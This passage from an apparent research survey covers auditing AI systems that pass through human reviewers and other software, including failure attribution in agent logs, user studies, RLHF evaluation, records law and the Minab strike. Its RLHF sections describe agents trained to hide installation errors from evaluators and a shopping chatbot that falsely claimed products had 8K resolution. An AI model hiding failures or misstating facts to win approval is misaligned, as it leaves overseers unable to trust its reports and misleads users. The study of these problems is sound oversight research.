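Wang and colleagues also found a problem in Who&When itself. In many of the hand-crafted runs, the language model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. The orchestrator stopped working, and the program running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

A text search of all 184 logs found this crash in 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs (45%) and in none of the others. In 25 of the 26, the program then printed such an answer. This count did not use Claude's annotation. Human labelers blamed the orchestrator in 4 of those 25 runs and another agent in 21, usually the one that browses the web.

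The labels may still be right, because the browsing agent may have made a serious mistake earlier that kept the team from finishing before the filter stopped the orchestrator. But the label omits the crash, so a method that names the browsing agent scores a point even if it misses the reason the run ended. Unlike in the hospital, where nurses hid the AI's errors, two pieces of ordinary software produced a bad answer here that looked like the agents' work.

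### When only the final text survives

All of these methods need the log. Copying an agent team's answer into an e-mail leaves behind the log, the tool results, any evidence against the answer and the record of which agent wrote what. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured part of this loss by removing the agents' names from the Who&When logs. Three simple attribution methods identified the right agent in 35% to 54% of runs with the names, and in at most 4.2% without them.

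Their proposed solution, from March 2026, is implicit execution tracing, which builds a record of authorship into the text itself. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among candidates with different probabilities. Each agent has a secret key that makes some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less, in a pattern that changes with the preceding words. A reader wouldn't notice, but an auditor who holds all the keys can score each token against each agent's pattern. If xⱼ(a) is how well token j fits agent a, the score for a stretch of w tokens starting at position t is the average

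f(t, a) = (xₜ(a) + … + xₜ₊w₋₁(a)) / w.

One token is almost no evidence of which agent wrote it, since any of them might have chosen it, but over a longer stretch the score of the agent that wrote the text stands out. The auditor then uses a running total to find where the highest-scoring agent changes, much like the CUSUM chart that can detect when a medical model's performance is getting worse.

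In texts written by teams of four to six agents, this method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two general-purpose language models guessing from the text alone got less than a third right. The hidden signal didn't significantly reduce accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, though Nian and colleagues tested this on only one small model.

The benefit for failure attribution is much less clear. On the logs without names, tracing raised accuracy at identifying the agent responsible from at most 4.2% to between 21.5% and 24.5%. But picking at random from the agents' names would be right in 12% of the hand-crafted runs and 29% of the others, which is about as good overall. Tracing recovers which agent wrote what, but the simple attribution methods still use that information poorly.

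Tracing also requires every agent to apply its key when it writes, and a trusted auditor to keep the list of keys. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and the method isn't designed to withstand people who deliberately remove or forge the signal. Companies that run agents together could agree to use the method, but it can't trace text from an agent outside the scheme.

Even a perfect signal would identify only the author of a passage, and the error may have begun elsewhere. In the laptop example, the signal would correctly identify the purchasing agent as the author of the final report, but nothing in the report would lead the auditor to the inventory record. To make the error traceable to that record, the first agent would have to store the number 13 with its source and date, and pass both on with the order. In the study of 95 failed runs, Claude judged that keeping the source with each stored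 fact would have been the most direct remedy in 20 runs, more than any other measure. Nobody has yet rerun those tasks to see whether it would have prevented the failures.

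## What do developers miss when they test and train a model on its own?

Developers usually test a language model by giving it questions and scoring its answers. In use, a person decides what to ask and what to do with the reply, and other software may change the question or the reply. A test that leaves out these people and software can't measure how many of the model's errors people would catch. It also misses errors that occur only because someone asked the question badly.

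### The same questions with and without users

In a 2025 preprint later published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios to about 1,300 members of the public. People who used chatbots were far worse at naming the patient's condition than the same chatbots were on their own.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) helps explain how this can happen. It compared models answering alone with people who could chat to the same models, using 396 multiple-choice school and university questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from a standard benchmark. The main study recruited 650 online workers and paid them 10 cents for each correct answer. Some used GPT-4o and others used Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model.

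People using GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone on 57% of the questions and better on 15%. With Llama, the weaker model, they did worse on 39% and better on 44%. This is partly because a model that is nearly always right leaves its users little room to improve on it. But this pattern means the benchmark exaggerates the difference between the models. GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher than Llama when each worked alone, but its users scored only 9 points higher than Llama's, or 5 points if they had tried the question themselves first.

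Chang and colleagues then looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user got a question wrong although GPT-4o alone had got it right 50 times out of 50. One might expect these users to have ignored a correct answer, but GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36% of the conversations. In 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. Most of these users had not copied the question closely in their first message, and some had left out information that the model needed. (GPT-4o itself classified the conversations, so these shares may be slightly off.)

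In the hospital example, the nurse affected only the catch rate. A user who writes the question also affects the error rate, so the error rate a developer measures in the laboratory may differ from the rate in use.

Users also corrected mistakes. When people answered a question alone and then again with a model's help, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and abandoned 10% of their right ones. Some users also reached the right answer on questions that a model alone almost always got wrong. In nearly half of those conversations, the model had given them the right answer, which suggests that the way they asked had helped it answer correctly.

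Studies of later models also show that people using a model can score lower or higher than the model alone. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people without scientific training access to several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. On LAB-Bench, a test of knowledge for biology research, models alone scored 60.5% and the assisted novices scored 42.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, the novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. The second result is weak evidence that people improved on the models, because only ten people took the written tests and a few of them found the exam's questions online.

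*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, also suggests that benchmarks may overestimate how much models help untrained people. It adds that people with more practice using the models might have done better.

All these models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may be better at working out what a user means. But better test scores don't guarantee that a model will do better in use. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real health conversations from four countries in the Global South. In every country, the share of high-risk conversations rose with each newer model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Nobody assigned the models at random, so people may have brought more serious problems to the newer ones. Still, a developer who looked only at benchmark scores would have had no reason to check whether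 real conversations were becoming riskier.

### How the form of a test changes the result

A test can also mislead about the model itself. In a widely reported study in *Nature Medicine*, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. They required it to answer with one of four letters, from A for staying at home to D for going to the emergency department, and forbade it to ask questions.

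In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much these rules mattered. In one case of severe asthma, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 trials when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. GPT-5.2 recommended it in 4 of 25 trials when choosing a letter and in all 25 when answering freely, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

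That result makes the original test look far too harsh, but a second experiment complicates the picture. The team ran 60 cases from the original study through six models. Four of the cases were clear emergencies:

| Form of the test | Emergencies rated as less urgent |
|---|---|
| Original wording, one letter as the answer | 17% |
| Message in a patient's style, free answer | 50% |
| Message in a patient's style, one letter as the answer | 21% |

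Free answers looked worst this time, but in every one counted as an error, the advice was to see someone the same day, which the graders had matched to C, a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In 60% of the free answers, the advice depended on something the patient had to check or report, such as whether a symptom was getting worse. Whether that advice is safe depends on what the patient does next, and no patients took part.

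Most researchers also test a different product from the one the public uses. They send questions through an API, which lets other programs use the model, because copying answers from a chat window is slow. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 patients' questions to the same OpenAI models both ways, three times each. GPT-5.3 asked for more information in 76% of its replies in ChatGPT and 54% of those through the API. GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern, with 52% in ChatGPT and 77% through the API. The medical content of the replies differed much less.

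If users tend to leave out details, as those in Chang and colleagues' study did, it could matter a great deal whether a chatbot asks for them. Pu and colleagues tested the two versions in new conversations with no memory or medical records, so the versions may differ more in ordinary use. Outside researchers can't easily check this because OpenAI doesn't publish all of ChatGPT's settings.

### Auditing the cascade

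Several other pieces of software, each from a different company, may sit between a model and its users. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) use "cascade" for how these components' effects build on one another. They argue that auditors should examine the cascade as well as the model.

One example is a mental health chatbot that a company offers its employees. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another company's classifier classifies these messages as a mental health crisis, so the system retrieves a crisis plan. A language model then writes a therapeutic reply, and the company ends up with a formal report about an employee who may only have had a bad afternoon.

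An audit of the language model would probably find nothing wrong, because its reply suited the crisis that the other software had described. The classifier might also pass a test on single messages, if the added messages about late nights had changed its answer. An audit of the whole chatbot would reveal the needless report but not its cause. To find the cause, an auditor could resend the same message with one component changed each time, first without the employee's old messages and then with a stricter classifier.

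The example is invented, and Neumann and Singh don't measure how often such things happen. In a real failed run from the Who&When collection, a content filter stopped the agent in charge, and another program then printed an answer that no agent had written. A test of either component alone could easily miss that combination.

The cascade is hard to audit mainly because its components can be combined in so many ways. Five components with three settings each allow 243 combinations, and an AI agent that chooses its own tools may create one nobody has tested. Usually no single company can see or change every component. Neumann and Singh suggest tracking how data changes at each handover, which would at least let auditors focus on combinations that occur in practice. They also warn that publishing too much about the components, such as a chatbot's safety instructions, could help people get around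 them.

Few audits focus on the connections between a system's parts, or between the system and its surroundings. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* screened 4,259 documents and found 58 about such audits. Even in this group, 69% assessed technical performance, and most of those evaluations measured the model. One audit claimed to cover melanoma classification systems but reported only figures such as the model's sensitivity.

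The review identified three qualities that are specific to connected systems:

| Quality | What an auditor asks | Share of the 58 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | Do the connected parts work together, for example with matching software versions? | 10.3% |
| Completeness | Does each process have everything it needs, and does the audit cover the settings where people use the system? | 8.6% |
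| Oversight | Who has the authority to decide, and do they use it? | 6.9% |

Of these, oversight is closest to the question of what an intermediary catches, but only four of the 58 documents (6.9%) address it. One of them examined whether social workers kept or changed their own risk scores after seeing an algorithm's. About two-thirds of the 58 documents proposed an audit without carrying one out. The searches date from November 2024, so they miss two years of work, including most audits of AI agents.

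### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

Intermediaries also affect how developers train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs and choose the ones they prefer. Developers then adjust the model to produce more outputs like those, usually using a second model that predicts which outputs people will prefer.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the people comparing outputs can't see everything the AI did. In one example, an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only a log, from which the agent can hide error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the evaluator has to guess whether the agent skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the failure.

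Suppose, using invented numbers, that a working installation is worth 10 points to the user and skipping the installation is worth 0. A failure shown in the log is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user finds out later. Half of all attempts succeed, and the log shows each success. When the log shows neither success nor failure, the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the agent skipped the installation, so the outcome seems worth 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2 points.

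| What the agent does | Average value to the user | Average value as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows any errors | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3 | 3 |
| Tries, and hides any errors | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1.2) = 4.4 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1.2 |

Training on this evaluator's feedback favours hiding errors, even though showing them is better for the user. The honest agent would look better only if the evaluator suspected a hidden failure behind more than two-thirds of silent logs.

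Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The evaluator's overestimate is the amount by which their judgement of what happened exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. An AI shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the truly best behaviour, it looks better to the evaluator and its average overestimate is larger. In the example, the average overestimate is 2.4 when the AI hides errors and zero when it shows them. The definition doesn't require the AI to intend anything.

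Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose another installation always works, but success leaves the log silent unless the agent adds a long report. The user gets 10 points without the report and 7 with it, because they have to read it. An evaluator who thinks that 40% of silent logs mean a skipped job will value a silent log at 6, so training favours the report. Lang and colleagues call it overjustification when an AI reduces the evaluator's underestimate but leaves the user worse off. More trust wouldn't fully solve this. If the evaluator valued silent logs at 8, training would stop favouring the report, but an agent that skipped the job would look as good as one that did it.

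Their main theorem is that at least one of these two problems must occur if training settles on a behaviour that isn't the best one and the best one doesn't look best to the evaluator. It assumes that feedback is unlimited and that the same events always produce the same log. The theorem doesn't establish how often real evaluators see too little, but in many jobs they plainly do. For instance, a nurse who approves a draft without opening the patient's record can't tell whether the draft gives the right date for the last blood test.

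If developers knew exactly what evaluators assume about the things they can't see, they could sometimes correct for it. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where ordinary training had led to the wrong behaviour. With the correction, training produced the best behaviour in three of them, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the software example, the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden errors, so developers can't learn from the feedback how much people object to the hiding. Real evaluators' assumptions are also much harder to know than a simulated evaluator's.

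### Feedback after the consequences

Another approach is to wait to collect feedback until people know how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot. In each case, the chatbot could see the features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It decided what to buy and judged which of two conversations gave better service.

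In the ordinary version, the customer gave feedback straight after the conversation. In the other, the customer gave feedback after learning something about the product they had chosen, such as whether it met their requirement. The researchers trained the chatbot on 10,000 of these comparisons.

They measured the benefit to the customer separately from satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so a customer who paid $600 when the cheapest suitable television cost $450 scored 0.75.

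Training on immediate feedback raised customers' satisfaction but pushed their real benefit below zero, which means that they would have done better to buy nothing. Training on feedback given after the outcome raised both satisfaction and benefit, and the benefit ended above zero. One customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three televisions had. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of them did, while the other chatbot told the truth. The pattern was similar for restaurant recommendations and advice on courses. Liang and colleagues also report that, in a study with real people, customers were better off and more satisfied with the chatbot trained on feedback after the outcome.

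The method works because the outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims. If the chatbot describes a 4K television as 8K, the customer finds out before giving feedback. The outcomes are simulated, so training the chatbot doesn't require anyone to buy a bad television.

Medicine would be much harder to simulate. The shopping simulation had a list of each product's true features, but no such list exists for a patient. A simulator would have to predict what happens after a treatment, and if it made the same mistake as the model and treated an unsafe dose as safe, the simulated patient would recover and the feedback would reward the mistake. Real outcomes avoid that problem but arrive late, and treatment changes them. The chatbots in these experiments were small (7 and 8 billion parameters), so the results are better evidence that immediate feedback can go wrong than of how badly it affects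 today's models.

### When a reviewer's edits become training data

A developer could use the hospital's record of drafts and final replies to train the next model to write what the nurses sent. Every error that a nurse missed would then count as approved, because the developer would be assuming that the nurses had fixed whatever was wrong.

Suppose that half of the 2,000 errors in the hospital's 100,000 drafts are wrong doses and half are missing safety warnings. Nurses catch 90% of the wrong doses and 30% of the missing warnings, so the overall catch rate is still 60%. Suppose also that each new model learns to make exactly the errors left in the replies the nurses sent, and that the nurses stay equally careful and add no errors of their own.

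| Model | Wrong doses | Missing warnings | Corrected | Delivered | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 60% |
| Retrained once | 100 | 700 | 300 | 500 | 37.5% |
| Retrained twice | 10 | 490 | 156 | 344 | 31% |

Patients are better off after each retraining, so the edits are worth using. But the remaining errors are increasingly the kind nurses tend to miss. After the first retraining, corrections fall by 75%, while errors that reach patients fall by only 37.5%. A manager who judged the model by the number of corrections would think it had improved twice as much as it had for patients.

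Real edits would be less useful than these. In Biro's experiment, some physicians edited a draft but left its serious error in place, and a developer would probably treat such a reply as a corrected example. Tired reviewers' decisions would be even less useful for training. Anthropic's testers approved about 86% of the dangerous commands they saw.

Training can even make the model worse if the developer rewards it for drafts that nurses leave unchanged. Nurses missing errors isn't enough to cause this. If they changed 30% of the drafts that lacked a necessary warning and 1% of those that included it, the model would still earn more reward by including it. But warnings make messages longer. If nurses shortened 35% of the drafts that included the warning, the model would learn to leave it out, and nurses would send a larger share of drafts unchanged. Similarly, the shopping chatbot's ratings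 improved as its customers did worse.

Recording the reason for each edit would help the developer separate corrections from changes of style. To find the errors that nurses missed, the developer would still need to check a random sample of approved drafts. In the original model's first year, a sample of 1,000 would contain about eight errors, seven of them missing warnings. Those errors would suggest what the nurses were overlooking, but they would be far too few to train the model to stop leaving out warnings.

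## Who holds the records, and what does the law require of them?

A developer can check a random sample of approved drafts only if somebody saved the drafts and is free to share them. Usually several organisations each hold part of the record. The law requires some of them to keep or disclose their part, but several laws require less when a professional has reviewed the AI's output.

### Who sees what

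The hospital's reply system might involve a company that trained the language model, a software firm that built the reply tool, the hospital, its nurses and its patients. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) concludes that nobody in a chain like this has complete information. Users, for example, may not know about faults that someone earlier in the chain has already found.

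| Party | Usually can see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider (trained the language model) | Known faults in the model; requests and outputs, for as long as its contracts let it keep them | The nurse's changes; what happened to the patient |
| Application builder (made the reply tool) | The tool's instructions and settings; the drafts; sometimes the edits | The model's training data; what happened to the patient |
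| Deployer (the hospital) | Patient records; complaints; drafts and final replies, if it saves both | Faults that suppliers haven't disclosed; the same errors at other hospitals |
| Professional (the nurse) | The draft; the patient's record; the reason for each edit | The tool's hidden instructions; errors in drafts that colleagues checked |
| Affected person (the patient) | The reply; what happened afterwards | The draft; often, whether AI had any part in the reply |

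Contracts can change these positions. A large hospital group might persuade a supplier to disclose its test results, but a patient has no such bargaining power.

Suppose another customer tells the model provider that the model sometimes drops the word "not" when it summarises long records. The hospital's nurses correct a few such drafts each week, and each nurse assumes the errors are isolated. The hospital doesn't know that they share a cause, and the provider, which knows about the fault, doesn't know that it has affected the hospital's drafts. A patient who receives a reply with an uncorrected error has no reason to contact the model provider, and may not know which company it is.

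### Hidden interactions

Some faults arise because components are connected in ways their users don't know about. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents a chain as a graph, with a point for each model or dataset and an arrow from each one to anything built from it. If the maker of a component can see only m steps back along the arrows, a hidden interaction is one between components more than m steps back.

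One of their examples of a supply chain is an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains a language model, and the app's developer trains it further on records from two hospitals. Suppose one hospital had filled gaps in its records with sample notes from a public collection, and the language model had already learned from the same collection. A developer who can see one step back knows about the model and the two sets of hospital records. The public collection is two steps back, so the developer doesn't know that it fed into both the model and one hospital's records.

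The app may then be overconfident about cases like those in the sample notes, because it has learned from them twice. If the developer also tests the app on some of that hospital's records, the results will look better than they should. Even if everyone's documentation were accurate, the developer would have no reason to look for the problem. An auditor would have to compare the model's training data, which one organisation holds, with the hospital's sources, which another holds.

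The example doesn't show how common such connections are. Even with a full list of components, the cause of a particular error can be hard to find. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that different inputs can lead to the same output, so an investigator working backwards from a bad result may find several possible sources.

### What privacy terms let a provider keep

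The model provider is well placed to notice when many customers have the same problem, but it may not be allowed to keep the evidence. When a company processes personal data on a customer's behalf, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a contract under which the company acts only on the customer's instructions. When the service ends, the company must delete or return the data, as the customer chooses. US health privacy law similarly lets a hospital's suppliers use patient data only as their contract or the law permits.

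Some model providers also offer business customers "zero data retention", which generally means that the provider doesn't store requests and replies once it has answered. A hospital has good reason to want this, because the provider can't leak records it doesn't have. But if a patient complains three months later, the provider can't look up what its model wrote, and only the hospital will have a copy of the draft, if it saved one.

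A provider can still spot possible problems without keeping patients' messages. For example, the application builder could tell it that nurses changed the dose in 3% of drafts last month, without sending any of the drafts. A sudden rise in that figure would be a reason to investigate.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported that it killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The US military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, which includes Anthropic's Claude among its AI tools. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports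 that the military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help.

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a Bloomberg interview that the company's principle was that "a human makes the final decision", and that he thought the military had followed it. He also said, "we don't know exactly how these models were used". The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) argues that these statements are hard to reconcile, because someone who doesn't know how the military used the model can't know whether the military followed the principle.

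The objection is right about what Anthropic could confirm for this strike. Amodei may have known that the military's procedures required human approval, and later reporting suggests that a person approved the strike. But that approval is weak evidence that the person had a real chance of noticing a mistake. The software testers in Anthropic's experiment also made the final decisions, and they approved most of the dangerous commands.

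The press accounts largely agree that the military's information about the site was out of date, but they disagree about AI's part. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology. Sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said the compound was probably on a target list the military had compiled over decades. Human analysts had missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer who didn't compare them with older images would have had little reason to doubt the target.

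Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. But that describes what some AI system might have done if somebody had asked it to check, and doesn't establish what Maven did.

Later reports suggest that the software and the people using it both played a part. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes a CNN report in which three sources said that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for "expediency". The targeting platform contained such alerts. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report, which said investigators had also found that the military missed an analyst's note about the site because its systems didn't exchange information.

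In October, Bloomberg reported that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven had included it among its recommended targets. Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the military's internal review, said some personnel had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site.

Much of this could be true at once. An old record could have mislabelled the school, Maven could have recommended it because of that record, and reviewers could have accepted the recommendation despite a warning. These questions remain open:

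- Would the military have struck the site anyway, because it was on the older list?
- Did the people who approved this target see a warning about it?
- What did Claude do, if anything? The Decoder's article credits it with suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day, while officials told The New York Times that it doesn't directly create targets.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Stronger evidence than his opinion would come from the target's file history, a record of what the reviewers saw and how long they looked at it, and any text that Claude read or wrote about the site. The military would hold most of these records, and Palantir might hold some. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that the biggest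 risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides.

### Laws that require less when a person reviews the output

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

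The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidelines that an organisation can't avoid the article, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, by having an employee give token approval to each result. They say the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. A person challenging a decision would need to know what the reviewer did, but the organisation holds that record.

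In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a different kind of intermediary, the German credit agency SCHUFA. After SCHUFA scored a loan applicant, a lender refused the loan. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but SCHUFA gave only a general description. It argued that it merely supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract.

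The Court based its reasoning partly on who holds the records. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would get no explanation of the score from either the lender or the credit agency. The agency would have no duty under these rules to give one, and the lender generally couldn't, because it wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by putting another company in the middle, but proving heavy reliance still takes evidence. Refusing 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores would be strong evidence that a lender relied on the scores, whether or not they were accurate. But an applicant sees only their own refusal, and the credit agency may not see any. The article may also change, since the European Commission proposed a rewording in November 2025 that would make automated decisions easier to justify as necessary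 for a contract.

US law exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device if a professional can check its reasoning. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the software must meet all of these conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
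- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA eased its approach in January 2026 guidance. Under its 2022 guidance, software generally had to offer a range of options, and a program that gave one specific recommendation counted as a device. The agency now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It still excludes software for urgent decisions because, it says, the professional wouldn't have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

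This exemption depends on what the software allows a professional to do, which may differ from what the professional does. CORA, the dermatology system that cites medical sources, gave physicians the passages behind each answer, which is the kind of information the last condition requires. The physicians still caught only 34% of its wrong answers. Makers of exempt software also have no duty to send device reports to MAUDE, so a regulator would have little chance of learning that professionals were missing the software's errors.

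A California law, AB 3030, has applied to clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices since January 2025. When they use generative AI to write messages about a patient's clinical information, they must say that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a person. They don't have to do either if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the message. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments or bills.

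In the hospital example, nurses read every draft, so none of the 800 wrong replies that reach patients in a year would need a notice. If the hospital sent the drafts directly, all 2,000 wrong replies would need one. Patients are safer with the nurses, but those who receive a wrong reply are less likely to suspect AI. If the physicians in Biro's experiment had been writing to real patients in California, the drafts with serious errors that they read and sent would probably not have needed a notice either. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to disclose its use of automation in a moderation decision even if a moderator took part.

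### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" AI systems, which include tools for recruitment and credit scoring. Human involvement doesn't normally remove a system from this category. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines a tool that reads applicants' CVs, scores them and produces a shortlist. The tool is high-risk even though human resources staff make the final choice.

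| Duty | What the Act requires | What may still go unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | The provider designs the system so that people can monitor and override it; the deployer assigns people with the training and authority to do so | The reviewers' catch rate |
| Logs | The system automatically records events; the provider and deployer keep the logs they control for at least six months | In most systems, the reviewer's edits and reasons |
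| Monitoring after sale | The provider collects and analyses data on performance, including data that deployers may supply | Corrections that the deployer doesn't pass on |
| Incident reports | The provider reports serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days | Errors that a reviewer corrected before they did harm |
| Explanations | The deployer explains the AI's role in certain decisions with significant effects, and the main elements of the decision | Details that the deployer's suppliers never disclosed |

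These duties cover much more of the chain between AI systems and the public than the laws with looser requirements when a person reviews the output. The duty to report a serious incident applies even if the AI caused the harm indirectly, such as through a doctor's or recruiter's decision. The right to an explanation also applies to decisions based on an AI's output, without the GDPR's condition that the decision be solely automated.

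But an investigator may not learn much from the log about what a reviewer did. The Act is most specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. Their logs must include who verified each result and the input data for any search that produced a match. They need not include the input data for searches that found no match, so an investigator may have little evidence about the people the system failed to recognise. The six-month minimum for keeping logs can also be too short. If a patient learns of a missed lung cancer eight months after a scan, the hospital may already have lawfully deleted the log.

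An explanation can become less accurate as it passes along the chain. Suppose the recruitment tool receives 1,000 applications, misreads the employment dates on 20 good CVs and leaves them off a shortlist of 50. The recruiter reads the 50 and never sees the mistake. One of the rejected applicants asks the employer for an explanation, and the employer has to ask the tool's maker, which may use another company's language model. Using proofs and experiments, Hopkins and colleagues found that explanations become less faithful as a supply chain gets longer and wider. Punzi and colleagues warn that gaps in what the model's developer discloses can also make it hard for the tool's maker to show that it complies with the Act.

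An amendment that lawmakers adopted in June 2026 addresses part of this problem. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider under the Act. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, describe the system's known limitations and failures, and give access for testing, unless it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. An original provider could therefore avoid these duties by forbidding such use, though this should also discourage honest companies from adapting its system that way.

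The same amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that certain other EU safety laws cover. Until the rules apply, an applicant who wants to know why an AI tool rejected them has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law. The Act would not have required any records of the Minab strike even if a European army had carried it out, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

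### The exemption for preparatory tasks

The AI Act has its own exemption that depends on a person's role. A system on the list of high-risk uses doesn't count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the decision. This can apply to a system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepares material for a person to assess. A listed system that profiles people, meaning it uses their data to evaluate things like work performance or behaviour, always counts as high-risk.

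A program that scores job applicants would therefore remain high-risk. A separate program that only turns CVs into a table might be exempt, since the Act gives converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. But if this program drops an applicant's last job, the scoring program will give that applicant a lower score, and the recruiter may never open the original CV and see the mistake.

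A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons, which gives a regulator something to check. For general-purpose AI systems, draft guidelines from May 2026 also limit a provider's ability to avoid the high-risk category through how it describes its product. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a sentence in the terms of service excluding high-risk uses isn't enough if the provider's other materials suggest that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

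### Expert judgement as a reason for lighter rules

There are good reasons to regulate a system less strictly when an expert checks its output. Doctors and nurses are trained, can examine the patient, unlike most software, and can lose their licence or be held liable for their mistakes. The FDA would waste effort by reviewing every program that looks up a guideline, since a doctor can read the guideline too. If every message that passed through an AI carried a notice, patients might stop reading the notices, including those on messages nobody had checked. AB 3030 also gives clinics a reason to have a professional read each draft, because they can then send it without a notice.

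Reed and colleagues note that when an AI only makes recommendations, the organisation using it remains responsible for preventing its staff from rubber-stamping them. In principle, this is better than detailed rules for every tool, because the organisation knows how much time its staff have and what they need to check. It works less well if the organisation gains from faster approvals and nobody outside can see how carefully its staff review the recommendations.

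Ben Green makes the best-known case against relying on human reviewers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies require. The policies can then make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable and shift responsibility from the agencies and companies that chose and built it to the officials who use it.

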